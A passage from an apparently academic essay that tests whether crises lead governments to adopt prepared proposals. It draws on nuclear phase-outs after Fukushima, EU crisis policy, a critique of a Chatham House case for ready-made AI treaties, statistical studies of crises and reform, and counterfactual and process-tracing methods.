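The score depends on how Switzerland is classified. The 2003 initiative was a complete constitutional text, so a researcher could count it as ready and count the ban on new reactors as its adoption. Then two of the three countries with a text adopted a phase-out, and none of the three without one did. Even if two of the six countries were going to act whatever texts they had, both would fall in the group with a text one time in five. A stricter researcher might say that a text two-thirds of voters had rejected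 eight years earlier was no longer ready. Then one of the two countries with a text acted, as did one of the four without. The score changes again if the Swiss ban doesn't count as adopting the initiative, which would also have closed the existing reactors.

A study's time limit can also change its result. The Swiss parliament passed its ban five and a half years after the accident, and voters confirmed it about eight months later. France looks like a partial success if the study ends in 2018 but a failure if it ends in 2023. Geddes found the same problem in an essay by the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that Chile's rival groups would eventually learn to stop driving up prices. His figures ended in 1961, after two years of unusually low inflation that did not last.

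The possibility principle gives no reason to leave out the three countries without a law. France got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors, which made a quick exit very hard, but its parliament voted for a large cut. Japan ran without any nuclear power for almost two years from September 2013.

Several rival explanations for Germany's decision remain. Sixteen days after the accident, the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg to end nearly six decades of Christian Democratic government there, and Merkel had reason to fear more such defeats. The strength of the anti-nuclear movement could explain both the 2002 law and the 2011 decision, even if the existing text made no difference. The reactors' owners had also accepted a phase-out in a 2000 deal with the government, so Germany could return to a negotiated settlement as well as a text.

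Countries' reliance on their reactors explains some of the pattern. Germany got a little over a fifth of its electricity from them and Belgium about half. But Britain got only about a sixth and carried on with nuclear power. Belgium also had no full government until December 2011, because its parties were still negotiating after the June 2010 election.

Some countries had already drafted other policies. British ministers first published a draft planning statement for new reactors in 2009, and Parliament approved the final version, which listed eight sites, four months after the accident. The statement would not count as a response under the relevance rule, but it shows that ideas prepared before a crisis can support opposite policies.

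Japan's cabinet approved a bill to guarantee prices for renewable electricity on the morning of the earthquake, hours before it struck. Parliament passed the bill that August, after Prime Minister Naoto Kan had made its passage a condition of his resignation. Researchers will find few clearer examples of a proposal that was ready before a crisis. But because the cabinet had already approved the bill, it might well have passed without the disaster.

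### One crisis, two proposals

The alternative is to compare what happened to different proposals under the same governments in the same crisis. In the spring of 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the European Union had two old ideas available for sharing economic risk between its members.

One was a common fund to support national unemployment systems in a recession. Economists had discussed versions of it since the 1970s, and Ursula von der Leyen had promised one in 2019 before she became president of the European Commission. On 2 April 2020 the Commission proposed SURE, a temporary scheme to lend governments up to €100 billion to help pay workers whose hours had been cut. The member states adopted it on 19 May and eventually borrowed about €98 billion.

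The other was common deposit insurance. National schemes protect bank deposits up to €100,000, and in November 2015 the Commission proposed a law that would gradually replace the euro area's separate national funds with a shared one. The pandemic did not revive it. In June 2022 the finance ministers set it aside to work first on the rules for failing banks.

Deposit insurance and the unemployment scheme were far apart on the readiness scale, although people sometimes describe both as ready proposals, one of which succeeded. Deposit insurance was grade 5 because it was a full legal text from the only body entitled to propose it. The unemployment scheme was grade 2, or perhaps 3, because it had no legal text at the start of 2020 and differed from SURE, which offered loans to support shorter working hours instead of insurance for unemployment benefits. The EU adopted SURE, which officials wrote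 in a few weeks, and did not adopt the deposit insurance proposal.

If a search of the Commission's files found no earlier draft of SURE, SURE would be a strong counterexample to the claim that a major change needs a ready proposal. It fits the weaker claim that governments build on ideas already in circulation, which in this case included the national short-time work schemes that Germany and other countries had run for years.

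The comparison rules out some explanations, since the same governments faced the same emergency. But the two proposals differed in much more than readiness:

- Lockdowns cost people work at once, whereas there was no wave of bank runs. Under a strict relevance rule, deposit insurance did not address the crisis and doesn't count as passed over at all.
- SURE was temporary and its loans had to be repaid. Deposit insurance was permanent, and savers' money in one country might have covered bank failures in another.
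- Germany supported SURE. It had long insisted that banks in other countries reduce their risks before it would agree to share deposit insurance.
- The member states could adopt SURE without a vote in the European Parliament, under a treaty article for emergencies. Deposit insurance needed the Parliament's agreement.

A banking crisis would be a fairer test of the deposit proposal. The failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse in March 2023 came close to being one, and two years later the EU had still not adopted the proposal. But neither bank was based in the euro area, so this was a weak test.

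### Auditing a case for AI treaties

The advice to prepare AI agreements rests on comparisons like these. In a paper on AI governance for Chatham House, a policy institute in London, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rivalry between the United States and China, weak institutions and the power of private companies make binding agreements close to impossible now. They argue that a crisis could change that, but that leaders will have no time then to negotiate from scratch, so governments should have "off-the-shelf" agreements prepared.

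Chatham House sets three conditions for such an agreement. States must already have settled its core, including the main obligations, the wording and, in general terms, how to handle compliance. Its parts must be modular, so that governments can fit them to whatever crisis occurs. Those who carry it out must be ready to use existing means of enforcement. The first condition requires far more than a good draft. The agreement must rate high on the scales for both text and backing, yet the paper describes the governments that must settle it as deadlocked. The paper's answer is that talks are easier when nothing is urgent, and that states can leave the hardest questions, such as who bears the costs, for later.

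The evidence comes from three case studies: the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry attack of 2017 (in which malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in a day) and COVID-19. According to the paper, they were chosen because they differed in global impact, in how much outcomes in one place depended on other places, and in the kind of response, which the paper labels interventionist, networked and improvised.

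The paper includes crises that changed little, which is better than listing only triumphs. It treats COVID-19 as a cautionary tale, a crisis with the scale and urgency to force cooperation that produced "little or no durable international architecture", and cites climate change as another disappointment. It says that not every crisis produces change, and that the use of a prepared draft still depends on political will at the time. It also says that the chapter is not a comprehensive audit of crises.

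But preparation wasn't among the reasons for choosing the cases. The three labels describe how governments responded, which is part of what the paper sets out to explain. It concludes that the response to 2008 succeeded because four conditions were all present: harm that fell on all the major powers, existing institutions, a clear understanding of the problem, and concentrated authority. Each condition can be present or absent, which gives sixteen combinations, and three cases can cover at most three. Since 2008 had all four conditions and COVID-19, in the paper's account, fell short, the comparison can't show which ones mattered.

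In Britain, WannaCry led to more central handling of cyber attacks, and the paper counts the response as a success. But the attack also "produced minimal international governance", which the paper attributes to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or prepared mechanisms. Without a rule for what counts as adoption, WannaCry can be used to support the advice either as a success or as a warning.

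All three case studies belong in the crisis row. In the international part of each, the paper does not name an already drafted agreement that governments adopted. It credits the success of 2008 to institutions such as central banks and the G20, and attributes the failures to the absence or weakness of such institutions. This is evidence for building strong institutions, which the paper also recommends, but not for drafting treaties in advance.

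The one agreement that it does describe as ready beforehand is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, the gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. According to the paper, a fully drafted, US-led text existed years before the politics came together. Yet it names no crisis that brought them together, and there was no sudden disaster to name. Kigali belongs in the cell with a ready proposal and no crisis. It suggests that prepared texts can succeed in quiet times, which makes the wait for a crisis look less necessary. (The paper also says that the amendment protects the ozone layer. HFCs replaced the gases that damaged it, and governments now limit them because they warm the climate.)

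The Kigali text also followed years of debate. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an amendment in 2009, the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed their own later that year, and governments argued over the subject until 2016. This resembles Kingdon's long "softening" more than the use of a text that had been set aside.

So the paper has no worked case of a crisis with a treaty text ready, which is the situation the advice is about. Several candidates exist, some in crises the paper mentions.

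| Case | Text available beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Crisis** | | |
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | No treaty draft comparable to the later ones | No treaty on accidents in the next six years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | International guidelines of 1984 and 1985 on assistance and on sharing information | Two conventions within five months |
| September 11, 2001 | A finished treaty against financing terrorism, with four ratifications | In force by April 2002 |
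| September 11, 2001 | India's 1996 draft of a general treaty against terrorism | Still not adopted two decades later |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Microsoft's outline, three months old, of a "Digital Geneva Convention" | Not adopted |
| **No crisis** | | |
| HFCs, 2009–16 | Several draft amendments | Adopted at Kigali |
| Weapons in space, from 2008 | A draft treaty by Russia and China | Not adopted |

Three Mile Island and Chernobyl make a useful pair because the same international agency dealt with both accidents but had guidelines ready only by the time of Chernobyl. The obvious rival explanation for the different outcomes is that Chernobyl was far worse and spread radiation across borders. The guidelines were also partly a response to Three Mile Island, so a crisis that seemed to change little may have led to the text used after the next one.

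The two terrorism treaties match the paper's advice even more closely. The attacks gave governments a strong reason to adopt both, and both had texts. In the same month, the UN Security Council made some of the financing treaty's provisions binding on every state. The general treaty stalled over whether its definition of terrorism should cover armed struggles against occupation and the actions of national armies, a dispute that predated the attacks and that drafting had not resolved. But the financing treaty was also much further along when the attacks came, because governments had approved its text in 1999.

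These cases are well known because of how they ended, so they can illustrate the cells but can't be used to estimate adoption rates. To estimate those rates, a researcher could grade every treaty draft that governments submitted to UN bodies in a given decade and follow each one through both crises and quiet years.

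## What large studies show about crises and policy change

Large statistical studies can include the crises that changed nothing. Researchers take every event that fits a fixed definition of a crisis, record what governments did afterwards, and compare it with what they did at other times. Most of these studies give little support to the idea that crises generally bring reform, although the results depend a good deal on how researchers define a crisis and a reform.

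### Financial crises and market reforms

Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues (2021), in *Policies in Hard Times*, followed 70 countries from 1973 to 2006. They used a list of crises by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, who define each type by a rule. For example, annual inflation of 20 per cent or more counts as a crisis, as does a government's failure to make a debt payment on time. The list gave them 306 crises: 107 banking crises, 106 inflation crises, 68 defaults on foreign debt and 25 on domestic debt.

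They measured reform with seven indices of economic policy that run from 0 to 1. A higher score generally means fewer government restrictions, although the banking index also rises when supervision improves.

Most governments loosened restrictions during this period, with or without a crisis, so a simple comparison of policy before and after each crisis would probably have shown plenty of reform. Crises were also common: 56 per cent of the yearly observations fall in the year a crisis began or the four years after it, so about that share of reforms would have followed a crisis by chance. To allow for this, the researchers estimated the equation

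*Y*ᵢₜ = α + β × PostCrisisᵢₜ + ρᵢ + γₜ + εᵢₜ

Here *Y* is the index for country *i* in year *t*, and PostCrisis is 1 for the five years beginning with a crisis and 0 otherwise. ρ captures lasting differences between countries, γ captures whatever happened everywhere in a given year, and ε is the remaining error. β estimates how far a crisis moves a country's policy away from its usual level and the worldwide trend. In the table of β below, estimates in bold differ from zero at the 5 per cent level.

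| Policy area | All countries | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 0.012 | 0.005 | −0.014 |
| Tariffs | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| Payments for imports and exports | **−0.040** | −0.022 | **−0.072** |
| Telephones and electricity | −0.013 | −0.014 | −0.012 |
| Banking | **−0.036** | −0.019 | **−0.077** |
| Securities markets | −0.021 | −0.004 | **−0.064** |
| Investment and lending across borders | **−0.050** | −0.028 | **−0.080** |

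No estimate shows a clear move towards freer markets. In autocracies, the banking index fell by 0.077, or about 17 per cent of its average. Gokmen and colleagues think autocrats who fear losing power restore restrictions to please the businesses that support them. After a crisis, anti-government demonstrations in autocracies rose by about 70 per cent of their average. The yearly chance of a change from autocracy to democracy also roughly doubled across the sample.

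They interpret the small estimates for democracies as a possible stalemate, in which the International Monetary Fund (IMF) presses for reform while unstable governments struggle to deliver it. The evidence for this is thin. Government crises became more frequent in democracies after a financial crisis, but the increase was not statistically significant in the main sample.

Some of the results for democracies are still informative because they are fairly precise. The banking estimate has a standard error of 0.013, which gives a 95 per cent range from a fall of about 0.044 to a rise of about 0.006. This makes it unlikely that a financial crisis typically leads a democracy to free its banks. For securities markets, the range is from a fall of 0.043 to a rise of 0.035, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

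The evidence that autocracies and democracies differ is weaker than the table suggests, because a significant estimate for one and an insignificant estimate for the other do not prove a difference. Assuming the two samples are independent, the gap in banking (0.058, with a standard error of 0.024) is hard to attribute to chance, but chance could explain the gaps in the other three areas where autocracies moved significantly. The size of the reversals is also uncertain. The estimate for cross-border investment in autocracies shrank from −0.080 to −0.021 when the researchers accounted for how far each country had already reformed before its crisis.

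### Political crises

In *Crises, What Crises?* (2006, final version 2010), Nauro Campos, Cheng Hsiao and Jeffrey Nugent asked whether economists had been studying the wrong kind of crisis. They studied about 100 countries from 1960 to 2000 in five-year periods. They measured economic crises by the largest one-year fall in output, the number of years of currency trouble and the balance of payments. Their political measures were revolutions, assassinations, how long the regime had lasted and how divided its politics were. They then looked at whether governments opened their countries to trade or loosened their labour laws.

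*Do economic crises lead to policy reform?*, a Credit Writedowns column on the results, describes the effects of economic crises as weak or "more frequently perverse", meaning that they held reform back. Political crises mattered more, but their effects went in both directions. According to Mahmalat's thesis *Fractionalization, Crises, and Reform* (2020), which reviews this research in detail, they made trade reform more likely and often made labour reform less likely. Two of the three political measures, a young regime and divided politics, are also poor signs of a crisis in the sense used here, because a country can have either for decades without anything happening that demands urgent action.

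Campos and his co-authors also reran an earlier analysis of Latin America with their own data. Economic crises seemed to have some effect on reform there, but the effect vanished when the researchers controlled for political crises. Political crises may have been the real cause. Economic crises may instead work by setting off political ones, in which case controlling for political crises hides part of their effect. Campos and his co-authors checked for links between the two kinds of crisis and report that their main finding held. But Gokmen and colleagues found that government crises became more frequent after financial ones across their whole sample, so it is hard to dismiss the possibility that economic crises work through political ones.

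In an older study, which Mahmalat summarises, Aaron Tornell (1998) found that among 108 countries the chance of trade reform was 60 per cent when an economic and a political crisis came together and 27 per cent when an economic crisis came alone. But one of Tornell's two signs of reform was a rise of more than 7 per cent in the ratio of trade to national income, which can happen without any reform. For example, if income measured in dollars falls by 18 per cent, about the drop Tornell required for an economic crisis, and trade falls by only 10 per cent, the ratio rises by almost 10 per cent (0.90/0.82 − 1).

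### How definitions change the answer

Mahmalat and Curran (2018), in *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, compared the evidence in 19 studies, including Drazen and Easterly's paper of the same title, and found it inconclusive for many of the best-known links between crises and reform. For example, three studies found a relationship between economic downturns and financial reform, and three did not.

Even the three studies that found a relationship do not all support the belief that crises lead to reform, because Mahmalat and Curran counted any statistically significant relationship, whatever its direction. In one of the three, Vincenzo Galasso's study of rich countries, downturns led to *more* regulation of finance. The nearest thing to a consensus in the review was on banking and debt crises, where all four studies found a relationship with financial reform. But in one of them banking crises set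 liberalisation back, and in another they made reform of budget rules less likely.

The results can also depend on the cut-off for a crisis. Two teams used the same data on financial reform but disagreed about whether inflation affected it. The team that found no effect had set its threshold at 50 per cent a year, while the other had used 20 per cent. The team with the higher threshold therefore put a country with 30 per cent inflation in the comparison group, while the other counted it as a crisis. The countries in the two samples also differed, so the threshold may not fully explain the disagreement.

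Using a single threshold to define a crisis can also hide effects that cancel out. In a study of 123 countries, Hans Pitlik and Steffen Wirth found the most economic liberalisation during deep slumps, less in periods without a crisis, and the least during medium-sized slumps. In an invented example, an index of reform might rise by 3 points in a deep slump, 2 in normal times and 1 in a medium slump. A researcher who puts equal numbers of deep and medium slumps into one "crisis" group will get an average of 2, the same as in normal times, and conclude that crises make no difference.

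A sharper disagreement may come from how researchers count reforms. In *What Determines the Likelihood of Structural Reforms?*, Agnello, Castro and colleagues studied 60 countries from 1980 to 2005, a period Gokmen and colleagues also covered. They found that foreign debt crises were the main trigger of financial and banking reforms, and that recessions helped bring about several kinds of reform. In a companion study, Agnello's team counted a reform whenever an index rose by more than 0.05 in a year and counted everything else, including falls, as zero. By that rule, a country whose index rises by 0.06 and then falls by 0.10 counts as having reformed, even though it ends up with more restrictions. Gokmen and colleagues would record the net fall. If crises make policy less stable, both teams' findings could be correct, because they measured different things.

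The length of the follow-up also matters. Saka et al. (2018) examined 94 countries between 1973 and 2015 and found that governments intervene temporarily in financial markets after a crisis, then resume liberalising. Gokmen and colleagues, however, found that reform resumed but, on average, did not fully make up the lost ground in the ten years after a crisis.

The clearest evidence that crises speed up reform comes from the countries that left communism. Fidrmuc and Tichit (2012), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Crisis*, followed 29 of them from 1990 to 2008 and measured each crisis by how far output had fallen since 1989. Governments reformed faster after deeper falls, and this held for all eight kinds of reform studied, including price controls, foreign trade and banking. An advantage of this measure is that it doesn't need a cut-off for what counts as a crisis.

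But these countries started with state-run economies, so they had an unusual amount to reform and little liberalisation to reverse. Many had also just replaced their rulers. Fidrmuc and Tichit used each country's earlier output loss to predict its later reforms. This reduces the risk of confusing cause and effect but doesn't remove it, because a government could begin a radical programme in one year, deepen the slump, and continue the programme in the next. Deeper slumps were also associated with slower progress towards democracy, so even in these countries a crisis did not speed up every kind of change.

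Mahmalat and Curran recommend paying more attention to whether people at the time saw a situation as a crisis. This would help with a country where 30 per cent inflation is normal, as long as the evidence of people's views dates from before the reform. A simpler improvement is to compare a country with its own past. In a study of Latin America, how far income had fallen from its previous peak predicted reform better than the other measures of crisis.

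### Natural disasters and the meaning of a null result

Government policy helps cause economic crises, which makes it hard to separate the crisis from the response. Studying earthquakes avoids this problem because policy does not cause them. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, examined whether 85 countries improved their disaster-risk policies after suffering more or worse disasters than usual.

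The researchers measured policy using governments' ratings of their own progress under a 2005 international agreement. Governments scored themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and public education. The researchers compared each country's average rating for 2007–11 with its average for 2011–15. They then examined how these changes related to four measures of disasters in 2007–11: the number of disasters, the deaths, the people affected and the economic losses, each as a multiple of the country's long-term average. The relationships were very weak and slightly negative overall.

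The study shows how easily a collection of cases could mislead. Of the 85 countries, 63 reported an improvement, or about three in four. Anyone who picked a dozen disasters at random and looked for better policies afterwards would find about nine apparent successes, even if the disasters had contributed nothing. Swaziland reported the largest improvement after a period when disasters had affected fewer people than usual.

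Failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than finding that there is none. The average improvement across the five policy areas was about 0.19 points. Countries varied a lot around this, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in rich countries and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the other income groups. If the countries split evenly into those hit harder than usual and those not, and the standard deviation is 0.45, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is

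1.96 × 0.45 × √(1/42 + 1/43) ≈ 0.19

Disasters could therefore have doubled a typical country's progress, and the study might still have missed it.

An effect that occurs only after rare, enormous events would be even harder to detect. The disaster database includes any event that killed ten people or affected a hundred. Australia is recorded as having nearly three times its usual number of disaster deaths, but the total was only 21. Few of the events in the database would count as crises under a rule based on front-page coverage or large losses. Suppose one country in twenty suffers a disaster big enough to alarm its government, and this raises its rating by a full point. The average effect across all countries would be only 0.05 points, far below the margin of error. The study is good evidence against the idea that ordinary disasters lead governments to prepare, but much weaker evidence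 about the effects of catastrophes.

Chile and Japan stand out in the data for their economic losses from catastrophes, but their ratings changed differently. Chile's losses were 5.5 times its 30-year average, and its rating rose by 0.85, the second-largest rise of all. Japan, which had the earthquake and tsunami of 2011, suffered losses 3.4 times its 30-year average, but its rating did not change.

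Japan's zero also shows how crude such a measure can be. The government created a new nuclear regulator in 2012, and parliament had already passed the law on renewable electricity, but the officials' ratings covered neither. The ratings are the officials' own opinions. Nohrstedt and colleagues point out that nobody rewarded or punished governments for their scores, so there was little reason to cheat. An official may still give the same rating before and after a real change, or a better one after a change that exists only on paper. Governments often respond to disasters by ordering reviews or moving responsibilities between agencies, and a five-point scale can't reliably show whether these steps had any effect.

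### Gun laws after mass shootings

Laws are a better record of policy than self-assessment. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2020), whose work UCLA Anderson Review summarises, collected more than 20,000 firearm bills and about 3,200 firearm laws from US states between 1989 and 2014. They compared what each state's legislature did in the year after a mass shooting there with what it did in other years and with what other states did.

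A mass shooting increased the number of firearm bills introduced in the state where it happened by about 15 per cent. In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled. In states with Democratic-controlled legislatures, the researchers found no significant effect on the laws enacted. They also found no significant increase in laws that tightened restrictions. The typical state passed only two or three gun laws of any kind a year, so even a doubling means few extra laws.

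A researcher who counted only bills or only restrictions would have missed the main change in the law after shootings, concluding in the first case that shootings lead to action on guns and in the second that nothing happens.

Comparing states with each other works less well when a shooting makes news in all of them. New York tightened its gun laws in January 2013, a month after a gunman killed 26 people at a school in Connecticut. The comparison does not count New York's law as a response to that shooting, because it happened in another state, and the law makes Connecticut's own response look less unusual. The study therefore measures the extra effect of a shooting close to home, and may understate the effect of the few shootings that shocked the whole country.

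How economic policy responds to a crisis also depends on who is in power. Fidrmuc and Mayes found that right-wing governments freed their economies after periods of high inflation but did little after a fall in output. They suggest that inflation threatens these governments' core supporters, while recessions do not. If they are right, a government's response depends on whom the crisis hurts as well as how severe it is.

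### What the studies leave open about preparation

Each study bears on a different part of the lying-around thesis, and some bear on it only indirectly.

| Crises studied | Version of the thesis | What the result means for it |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crises | A crisis is necessary for major change | Counts against it, since large moves towards freer finance were less likely after a crisis than at other times |
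| Economic and political crises | A crisis is necessary for major change | Weakens it for economic crises. Political crises helped trade reform and often hindered labour reform |
| Natural disasters | A crisis is necessary for major change | Says little, since most countries improved without unusual disasters but few of the improvements were major |
| Mass shootings | The stock of ideas decides the content | Counts against it, since legislatures responded to similar events according to which party controlled them |

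For the first row, Gokmen and colleagues counted jumps of more than 5 or 10 per cent above an index's recent average. They found that upward jumps in banking and cross-border investment were less likely in the five years after a crisis, so governments must have made such changes at other times. However, a 10 per cent jump may be too small to count as "real change", and some of the reforms may have followed another kind of crisis, such as a revolution.

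The last row is less conclusive than it looks, because the researchers did not record which proposals were available in each state. Republican legislators may have had more proposals for loosening the law available to them. If so, the available ideas and the party in power would predict the same result.

None of these studies measured readiness. Their authors recorded crises and policies, and sometimes the type of government, but not whether anyone had worked out a proposal beforehand. They test the role of crises and leave the role of preparation open. In each study, the average effect of a crisis on the chance of reform is a mixture:

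average effect = *r* × *E*₁ + (1 − *r*) × *E*₀

where *r* is the share of governments that had a ready proposal, *E*₁ is the effect of a crisis where one existed, and *E*₀ is the effect where none did. Suppose that 5 per cent of governments had a ready proposal, and that a crisis raised their chance of reform by 30 percentage points and nobody else's at all. The average effect is 1.5 points, which most of these studies would report as no effect, although preparation made all the difference. If a crisis instead raises every government's chance by 1.5 points, the average is the same and preparation is useless. A large average effect would be just as ambiguous.

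The closest thing in this research to having proposals ready is IMF involvement, since the IMF arrives in a crisis with a list of reforms. Gokmen and colleagues found that democracies were more likely to turn to the IMF after a crisis, yet on average they liberalised no more than usual. Among the studies that Mahmalat and Curran reviewed, some found that IMF programmes helped reform, several found little or no effect, and one found that Latin American countries with more IMF involvement opened up less to trade. These findings count against the idea that a list of proposals is enough. But the IMF also brings loans, conditions and often public resentment, so its record can't show what a list would do by itself.

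To separate *E*₁ from *E*₀, researchers would have to grade the proposals in each country before the crisis and include the grades in the comparison. State gun laws would be a good test case, because legislatures date and publish their bills, and software could check how much of each new law matches a bill from before the shooting. Poliquin expects preparation to matter more in future. He told UCLA Anderson Review that with better organisation, gun control supporters would have champions "ready to promote specific policies" whenever the issue makes news. Earlier campaigners had lacked such champions. The data from 1989 to 2014 could serve as the baseline for testing his prediction.

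## Asking what would have happened without the prepared proposal

Even a complete set of graded proposals from every state would not show whether the drafts caused laws to pass, because the legislators who most want a law are also the most likely to have a bill on file. Crediting a law to a particular draft requires a counterfactual claim about what the government would have done without that draft.

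The counterfactual for a prepared proposal removes only the written text. The crisis, its date, the people in office, their advisers and the general knowledge of the subject stay the same, but nobody has written a bill or treaty that officials could enact with little further drafting. A counterfactual that also changes the president or removes the officials' wish to act doesn't isolate the effect of the text.

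A prepared proposal could affect adoption, content or speed. Without it, the government might have done nothing, passed different provisions, or passed the same provisions later.

Speed matters most when a policy window is about to close. If the chance that the window is still open falls by 2 per cent a day, a law that arrives 20 days late has 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent, of the chance it would have had on time. If the window stays open for a year, the same delay barely affects the law's chance.

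### Rules for changing the past

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that researchers with few cases can't avoid counterfactuals, which the historian E. H. Carr had dismissed as parlour games. Someone who says that a draft caused a law must either find similar real cases without a draft, as in a comparison across countries, or imagine this case without one. Advocates can easily imagine a past in which their own draft made the difference. Fearon asked researchers to describe the imagined case openly and to defend it with known facts and independently supported general principles, but he did not settle how far anyone should trust it.

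Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin drew up the best-known rules for counterfactual reasoning in 1996. *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy, 2015) restates and extends them. Three are especially useful here.

A counterfactual should make only a small change to history. A few hundred ballots in Florida would have made Al Gore president in 2001, so it is reasonable to ask whether Gore would have invaded Iraq. Asking whether a democratic Soviet Union would have fought the Cold War is much less useful, because whatever made the country democratic by 1945 would have changed much else too.

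The imagined world must also be consistent with itself and with the known facts. Robert Fogel, an economic historian, tried to estimate how the American economy would have grown without railways, and suggested that cars might have arrived earlier. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country able to build cars could also have built railways. Fearon calls this requirement "cotenability", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word, meaning that the supposed change must be able to exist alongside everything else in the story.

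Finally, the reasoning has to have implications that someone can check. For example, a researcher can test the claim that "officials could never have written this in six weeks" by looking at how long officials took to write other laws.

Counterfactuals that remove a prepared proposal often fail the test of cotenability. Suppose an influential ministry has wanted a new power for years and keeps a draft law in its files. If we imagine that the draft is missing because the ministry never wanted the power, we have also removed the demand for the law. A better counterfactual is that the ministry wanted the power just as much but had no draft because its lawyers had spent the previous year on another bill.

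Levy also warns about events that return history to its original course. A Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku in 1965 is often cited as a cause of the escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another such incident would have come along soon. Similarly, a government that misses a chance to pass a law because no text is ready may get another chance a few months later, when the text is complete.

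According to Fearon, someone who thinks a crisis mattered more than a draft proposal must consider what would have happened if the crisis had come with no draft available, and what would have happened to the draft if there had been no crisis. If governments had already rejected the proposal before the crisis, that rejection is a version of the second scenario, so only the first has to be imagined.

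### Near misses

Some of the most useful evidence comes from moments when a government could have changed course and did not. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Capoccia and Kelemen studied short periods when the usual limits on political choice loosen and leaders' decisions have unusually lasting effects. They argue that a period of real uncertainty can also end with the old arrangements restored, and they object to identifying such periods by the change that followed, as many scholars do. They count these near misses as negative cases. An earlier book by Capoccia covered European democracies between the world wars that survived a crisis as well as those that collapsed.

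They also recommend looking at available options that leaders considered and narrowly rejected. This keeps the imagined change small, and the records can be surprisingly good, since officials often write as much about a rejected option as about the one they chose.

A near miss is a stricter category than a passed-over proposal. A draft that no minister opened was passed over, but we can learn little from it about what the ministers might have done. If a cabinet debated the draft and rejected it by one vote, the minutes may show what decided the matter and whether anyone raised the quality of the text.

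### Process tracing

Process tracing is the search within one case for evidence that distinguishes between rival explanations. The researcher examines the steps between the supposed cause and the result, and asks which traces each explanation would have left. Bennett and Checkel (2012) set out the method's philosophical roots and good practice in *Process Tracing*.

Some evidence is almost essential to a claim. If a draft shaped a law, for example, the people who wrote the law must have had the draft or known what was in it. Methodologists call checking for such evidence a hoop test, because the claim must pass through the hoop to remain under consideration. Passing gives the claim little support, since officials may know of a draft and ignore it.

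Other traces would be unlikely to exist if the claim were false. A "smoking gun" of this kind would be a note from the night of the decision in which a minister writes that they chose a measure because it was the only one with a usable text. The absence of such a note would not refute the claim, because ministers seldom write them and archives lose them.

How much a piece of evidence should change one's mind depends on how likely it was under each explanation. Starting from even odds, the probability that preparation mattered after finding evidence *E* is

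P(*E* if preparation mattered) ÷ [P(*E* if it mattered) + P(*E* if it did not)]

This is Bayes's rule for two equally likely explanations. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each row starts again from 50 per cent.

| Evidence | Likely if preparation mattered | Likely if it did not | Belief if found | Belief if sought and not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old text copied into the law | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
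| The law's drafters had the old text before they began | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Leaders testify that they had no other workable text | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |

Copied text is weak evidence that drafters needed the prepared proposal, because busy drafters copy old wording whether or not they need it. Finding copied text multiplies the odds that they needed it by 80/60, or 1.33. The testimony is much less likely to be found, but it multiplies those odds by 30/5, or six.

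If the copying and the testimony were independent, finding both would raise the odds that preparation mattered to 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. They may not be independent, because an official who copied an old bill has a reason to say later that there was nothing else to use. The testimony then partly repeats what the copying already showed. If the witness is instead the bill's author, speaking ten years later, there might be a 20 per cent chance of hearing such a statement even if preparation made no difference. That testimony would raise belief only to 60 per cent. A reader who began by thinking there was one chance in ten that preparation mattered would reach only 40 per cent after the best testimony in the table.

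### Showing that an idea had an effect of its own

A draft usually has supporters with interests, so a researcher has to separate the effect of the idea from the effect of those interests. Jacobs (2013), in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, asks for evidence that decision-makers held the idea, that they applied it to the choice in question, and that it was not simply a product of the circumstances in which they chose.

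All three are hard to establish. Politicians have reasons to present self-interested decisions as good policy, much of the process happens in people's heads, and voters and ministers tend to appoint people whose beliefs already suit them. Jacobs therefore gives more weight to private discussions than to speeches, though officials also try to persuade each other in private.

Jacobs studied the design of Germany's public pension scheme in 1889. Its planners thought of it as a form of insurance, and in the records they discuss the kinds of calculation an insurer would make. Nobody in the records mentions the danger that later governments might spend the accumulated fund, although opponents of the fund would have gained from raising it. The fund was gone within 30 years. This omission suggests that the insurance idea had narrowed everyone's attention, and was not only an argument used by one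 side. The omission counts as evidence because the records are fairly complete, cover several settings and include people who had a motive to mention the danger.

Another method is to follow the same people or institution over time. Jacobs cites Judith Goldstein, who found that Congress and presidents kept cutting American tariffs after the war even as the country's trade position worsened and industries lobbied for protection. If beliefs and choices stay the same while incentives change, the incentives are a poorer explanation of the choices.

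If a department asks for the same power before and after a crisis, the crisis did not create the request, but the department's lasting interest in the power may explain both the request and the draft proposal. To conclude that the draft made a difference, a researcher needs signs that officials wanted several things and got the ones that had already been drafted.

### Where the PATRIOT Act came from

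The USA PATRIOT Act is often cited as an example of a crisis leading to the adoption of prepared ideas. President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. It gave investigators wider surveillance powers and tightened the rules on money laundering and immigration.

Both critics and defenders of the USA PATRIOT Act have stressed how much of it was old. In *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (History News Network, 2005), a New York Law School professor recalls that many observers had called the bill a collection of extreme proposals that Congress had repeatedly rejected. *The USA PATRIOT Act*, the Department of Justice's defence of the law for the public, describes its changes as "modest, incremental" and says Congress retrofitted existing legal principles.

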